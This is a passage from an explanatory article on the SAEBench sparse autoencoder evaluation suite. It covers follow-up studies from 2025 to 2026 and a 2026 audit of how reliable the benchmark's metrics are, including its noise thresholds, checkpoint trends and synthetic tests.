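The suite covers only one layer of each model, but scores in the Gemma Scope results varied by layer. Sparse probing scores were higher at later layers. Unlearning scores were highest at earlier layers and fell to nearly zero at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, regardless of SAE width. A poor unlearning score at a late layer may therefore have little to do with the SAE's design.

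### Simple baselines

On sparse probing, every SAE did significantly better than a simpler method, a classifier that used individual entries of Gemma's activation vector instead of latents and scored 0.65. The SAEs' lead over PCA grew substantially as $k$ rose from 1 to 5, so SAEs may be most useful for concepts that need several latents. In a separate comparison, Gemma Scope SAEs had much higher interpretability scores than PCA, individual neurons or entries of the activation vector.

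For RAVEL, Karvonen and colleagues trained a supervised method that learns its own directions for the task. They use its score of 0.87 as a "skyline", an indication of what is achievable. Unlike an SAE, this method learns from examples of the attributes it has to change, so it cannot discover concepts that nobody has labelled. But it is the relevant comparison for someone who already knows which fact to edit. The researchers acknowledge that baseline methods outperform SAEs on several of the suite's tasks.

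The same difficulty limits most of the suite's other evidence. Sparse probing, absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL need labelled concepts, and the labels cover only a small fraction of what an SAE with 65,536 latents might represent. Two SAEs could score alike on professions and first letters but differ greatly on other concepts. The scores also don't capture what a researcher might learn by studying latents by hand.

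As a further control, Karvonen and colleagues trained 16k TopK SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy of it with random weights. A random network has learned nothing about language, so its SAEs should score low on a good test. Their scores were clearly low on sparse probing and SCR, but on automated interpretability they were only slightly below those of the SAEs from the trained model.

On TPP, the SAEs from the random network scored higher. Karvonen and colleagues caution against reading this as a fault in the test, because TPP measures changes in probe accuracy and the probes on the random network started with much lower accuracy. That is a good reason not to compare TPP scores across models, but it does not explain why the random network's SAEs scored higher. If a probe starts with lower accuracy, its accuracy has less room to fall, which should make a high TPP score harder to reach.

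## How later studies reused the autoencoders and tested the metrics, 2025 to 2026

### Dominant latents and hidden redundancy

Zhang and Wang studied about 610 SAEs, more than half of them from the two SAEBench releases. They downloaded all 252 SAEs of the 2025 suite and another 108 from Can Rager's account, in repositories whose names include the beta's date tag.

Interpretability tests usually count every latent equally, although some latents contribute far more than others. Zhang and Wang measured the share of an SAE's total activation that latent $i$ supplies on a token:

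$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{h_i(x)}{\sum_j h_j(x)}$$

They defined a latent's dominance as the average of this share, sorted each SAE's latents into four groups by dominance, and sampled 20 from each group. For each sampled latent, a language model read 20 passages that strongly activated the latent and wrote a description of at most 15 words. Using only the description, the model then ranked three new passages by how strongly they activated the latent. The score is the fraction of rankings that were exactly right, so random guessing would give one in six, or 17%.

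Across all the SAEs, the most dominant latents scored 61.8% and the others 64.1%. The gap was small, and about a third of the SAEs did not show it. Among the suite's SAEs, the gap was wider on Pythia-160M (6.3 percentage points) than on Gemma-2-2B (2.8). On Pythia-160M, it ranged from 1.1 points for Gated to 8.2 for Matryoshka and 9.8 for BatchTopK. P-anneal had the highest overall accuracy on that model, 72.9%, although it had done poorly in 2025 on loss recovered.

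Some of these comparisons rest on doubtful sparsity figures. Zhang and Wang report an average L0 (number of active latents) of 2,013 for the suite's Gemma SAEs, whereas Karvonen and colleagues had reported L0 values only up to about 1,000. If the three TopK-type designs met their targets, which average 210, the other four must have averaged about 3,400, more than the 2,304 entries in the activation. Different text or a mistake in loading the SAEs could explain the discrepancy. Zhang and Wang also describe the beta's ReLU SAEs as following Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, which the SAEBench team adopted only for the 2025 suite. Their results for the TopK-type designs are therefore more reliable than those for the rest.

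Zhang and Wang also looked for redundancy, counting two latents as redundant if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions was at least 0.7. In the median SAE, a latent in the most dominant group had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent.

One example comes from a 65k TopK SAE on Pythia-160M. One latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, they fired 316 and 57 times but only 7 times together, so they appear to represent separate concepts. Yet their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations made the same next word, "aim", more likely on most of 18 test prompts. Splitting one direction this way doesn't necessarily raise L0 or leave any latent dead, so the usual checks can miss it.

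The study also used the suite to compare SAEBench's tests with each other. RAVEL scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 with loss recovered, and TPP scores had one of 0.77. Zhang and Wang conclude that both tests depend mainly on reconstruction, because an intervention cannot work on a concept that the SAE fails to capture. But they ranked SAEs within each model and width without holding L0 constant, and all three scores rise with L0. The scores also do not always move together. In the 2025 results, Matryoshka SAEs with L0 between 40 and 100 scored highest on RAVEL but reconstructed less well than BatchTopK SAEs.

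### Interpretability scores and causal influence

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested how much automated interpretability scores depend on choices unrelated to the SAE. A main test case was one of the suite's BatchTopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, with an L0 of 160. They changed the text collection, drew new examples from the same collection, swapped the model that writes the descriptions and reworded the descriptions. They also compared the BatchTopK SAE with a Matryoshka SAE and a standard one.

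These choices together accounted for more of the variance than architecture did on all four kinds of score tested. For a score based on predicting activations token by token, the random draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance on Pythia-160M, and architecture for less than 7%. The Matryoshka and standard SAEs differed by 0.44 standard deviations on that score but by only 0.01 on another.

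The instability mostly affects individual latents. The measure closest to SAEBench's is how well a judge can tell activating passages from others. Its average ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across four text collections. But when the researchers drew new examples, only about 18% of the variance in this score came from lasting differences between latents. The ten most interpretable latents in one run may therefore differ from the top ten in the next. SAEBench averages over 1,000 latents, so its score is more stable, but a fair comparison with the stored scores still requires the same text and models.

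Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, counted the latents that noticeably affect the model's output, meaning those whose influence, estimated from gradients, exceeds a fixed threshold. In Gemma Scope, when the number of latents rose from 16k to about a million, the number that fire grew by a factor of 15.6, but the number above the threshold grew by a factor of only 4.35.

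To check other designs, Sarkar and Deka used TopK and ReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and four designs on Pythia-70M. They credit these to "EleutherAI sae-bench", but the models, designs and range of widths match the beta suite, so that is probably what they used. A sixteenfold increase in width multiplied the number of influential latents by 1.32 for TopK and 1.56 for ReLU. This suggests that most of the extra latents in a 65k SAE have little effect on what the model predicts. The growth depends on the threshold, though. With a threshold ten times lower, the growth in Gemma Scope rose from 4.35-fold to 21-fold, and the result failed the robustness criterion they had set in advance.

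### The 2026 audit

In May 2026 David Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, published an audit of its tests, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* It covers sparse probing, a newer 113-dataset version of it, automated interpretability, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. Chanin used Gemma Scope, two other public SAEs and newly trained ones, but not the released suite. Applying the results to the suite is therefore an inference. It is a reasonable one for Gemma-2-2B because much of the audit used the same layer of that model as the suite.

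#### Repeat runs

Chanin first ran each test five times on the same 65k Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. Any spread in the scores is then noise from the test. If $s$ is the standard deviation over the five runs, the smallest difference that one run on each of two SAEs can establish with 95% confidence is

$$\Delta = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy. The factor 2.78 is larger than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$.

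For TPP with 50 latents removed, the mean score was 0.094 and the standard deviation 0.021, so the smallest reliable difference is 0.083. A second SAE would have to score about 0.177, nearly twice as much, before a single run of each could show that it was better. At 20 latents, the setting of the 2025 comparisons, the threshold is larger than the score itself:

| Test | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
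|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.263 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 113-dataset probing, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

RAVEL's combined score varies much less than its two parts, cause and isolation, which have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. The errors in the two parts must almost cancel, apparently because a run that changes the chosen attribute more often also disturbs the others more often. Researchers should therefore compare the combined score rather than its parts.

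Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. With three runs per SAE, Chanin's formula gives about $2.3\,s$, or 0.036 for TPP at 20 latents. The audit's text gives $1.6\,s$, which is too lenient because it corresponds to the factor 1.96.

#### Scores during training

Chanin then trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each, three times as many as the suite's SAEs, and tested them at 28 checkpoints. Reconstruction, both kinds of probing, interpretability and RAVEL's combined score improved with training. SCR fell for all four SAEs with 500 latents removed. TPP fell for all four with 50 or more latents removed, but rose for three of them with 20 removed.

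Chanin treats these declines as evidence that the scores are wrong, since more training should produce a better SAE. This is less certain for SCR, which tests how cleanly an SAE separates concepts. Karvonen and colleagues had reported that longer training worsens absorption, and SCR might be correctly detecting that. At 20 latents, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs but rose slightly for the Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 50, as expected if absorption were responsible. But absorption does not explain why Matryoshka scores also fell when Chanin removed 50 or more latents.

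#### Synthetic activations

To compare scores with a known answer, Chanin used *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which generates artificial activations by adding up directions from a fixed list of 16,384. About two-thirds of these directions belong to hierarchies, in which a specific direction can be active only if a more general one is. Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each on such activations, covering five designs and seven levels of L0, and measured quality by how closely an SAE's decoder directions matched the true ones. Chanin also built a "perfect" SAE from the first 4,096 true directions.

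Sparse probing followed this measure fairly well, with rank correlations from 0.48 to 0.87 on concepts the SAEs could at least partly represent. SCR with 10 latents had a correlation of 0.65, yet it ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents, SCR's correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. TPP with 10 latents had almost no correlation (−0.03). On three altered versions of the synthetic data, SCR's correlation at 10 latents ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, though each version had only five trained SAEs.

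SCR and TPP can still detect a badly broken SAE. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE so that they no longer matched their latents, both scores fell to about zero and RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29. Sparse probing and automated interpretability scores did not change because those metrics do not use the decoder. A good score on either is therefore not evidence that changing a latent would have the intended effect.

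### What the audit changes about the 2025 findings

Matryoshka's lead on TPP no longer has much support. At 20 latents, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the audited SAE's whole score, and at 10 latents, the synthetic test found no link between TPP and SAE quality. Leading at several sparsity levels doesn't help if TPP measures the wrong thing. That flaw may also explain why SAEs from a random network scored higher than those from a trained one in 2025.

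The SCR result is harder to dismiss. Even if the reported lead of 30 to 40% is a relative gain, 30% of 0.263 is about 0.08, well above the threshold of 0.031, so Matryoshka probably does score higher on SCR. SCR's correlation with true quality was also still positive at 20 latents on the main synthetic data. But a higher score is weak evidence of a better SAE, because a perfect SAE can score lower than flawed ones.

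The audit also undermines the 2025 explanation of why most designs scored worse on SCR as they got wider. Karvonen and colleagues had removed up to 500 latents to rule out the possibility that 20 were too few for a wide SAE. The largest settings were the most informative part of that check, but at those settings SCR is negatively correlated with SAE quality on synthetic data.

Matryoshka's RAVEL result is the best supported, because the combined score varies little when repeated and improves with training. But Chanin could not check that score against known answers, because RAVEL needs real facts and a real language model. Matryoshka's narrow lead on sparse probing would have to exceed 0.035 with one latent, or 0.012 with five, to be reliable from single runs.

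The audit left out absorption because that test diagnoses one defect and does not measure general quality. The audit therefore neither confirms nor refutes Matryoshka's advantage on absorption, but the nested groups provide a clear mechanism for it.

#### Differences between training seeds

Repeating a test on the same SAE measures only the noise in the test. Training the same design with another seed produces a different SAE, and the suite has only one SAE per setting. Paulo and Belrose, cited in the audit, found that SAEs from repeated training runs share only about 30% of their latents.

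Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, which differed only in the number of nested groups, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished the variants: four measures tied to reconstruction or live latents, the 113-dataset test with one and with five latents, and RAVEL's combined score. For SCR at 20 latents, the seed accounted for 68% of the variance and the variant for 15%. On nine scores, including TPP at 20 latents and sparse probing with one latent, the best variant was different for each seed. If the best variant were random, all three seeds would disagree 38% of the time, so these scores were no better than chance at identifying a consistent best variant.

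The suite's seven designs differ more from one another than these four variants do, so their differences are easier to detect. Chanin's BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs differed on SCR at 20 latents by more than three times the fluctuation between checkpoints, although with only one seed per SAE. Seed noise is therefore less likely to reverse Matryoshka's lead over ReLU than to change the order of TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Gated, which were already hard to tell apart in 2025. It also makes it hard to confirm a small improvement to one of these designs by comparing a single run with the stored scores.

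Three seeds give only a rough estimate of these shares. Chanin also trained this group on 300 million tokens, fewer than the suite's 500 million. The noise measurements apply only to the SAEs tested, and they varied by up to about a factor of two between those SAEs.

### Newer tests and Gemma Scope 2

In the audit, the 113-dataset test, called sae-probes, was second only to reconstruction in reliability. It adapts a method by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) and is now part of SAEBench. The original sparse probing test uses five datasets, so one unusual dataset can affect the average much more. The new test also sets the strength of the classifier's regularisation (a penalty that limits overfitting) separately for each task, by trying several values on held-out data.

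Researchers can apply this test to the suite without retraining anything. According to Chanin, it takes 5 to 15 minutes per SAE on an H100, a data-centre graphics card, once Gemma's activations are stored. At that rate, the suite's 126 Gemma SAEs would take about 10 to 32 hours. But a good score would not show that an SAE is the best method for the task, since Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers using SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

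SynthSAEBench can test the suite's designs but not its trained SAEs, because those were trained on language model activations rather than synthetic data. Training an SAE on the benchmark takes 20 to 30 minutes on an H100, so running several seeds is practical. A researcher could first use it to check whether a new design recovers known directions, then train the design on Gemma-2-2B to compare it with the suite. Success on synthetic data may not carry over to language models, since nobody knows how closely the data's hierarchies resemble the concepts in a language model.

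Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, is the better starting point for studying a recent model because it covers the newer Gemma 3 models, for which the SAEBench suite has no SAEs. The SAEBench suite is more useful for comparing architectures, because its seven designs share one training recipe and already have scores. According to Chanin's audit, Gemma Scope 2's Matryoshka SAEs draw new sizes for the nested groups at every training step, whereas the original design keeps them fixed. The sizes are sampled evenly on a logarithmic scale, so training covers the whole range.
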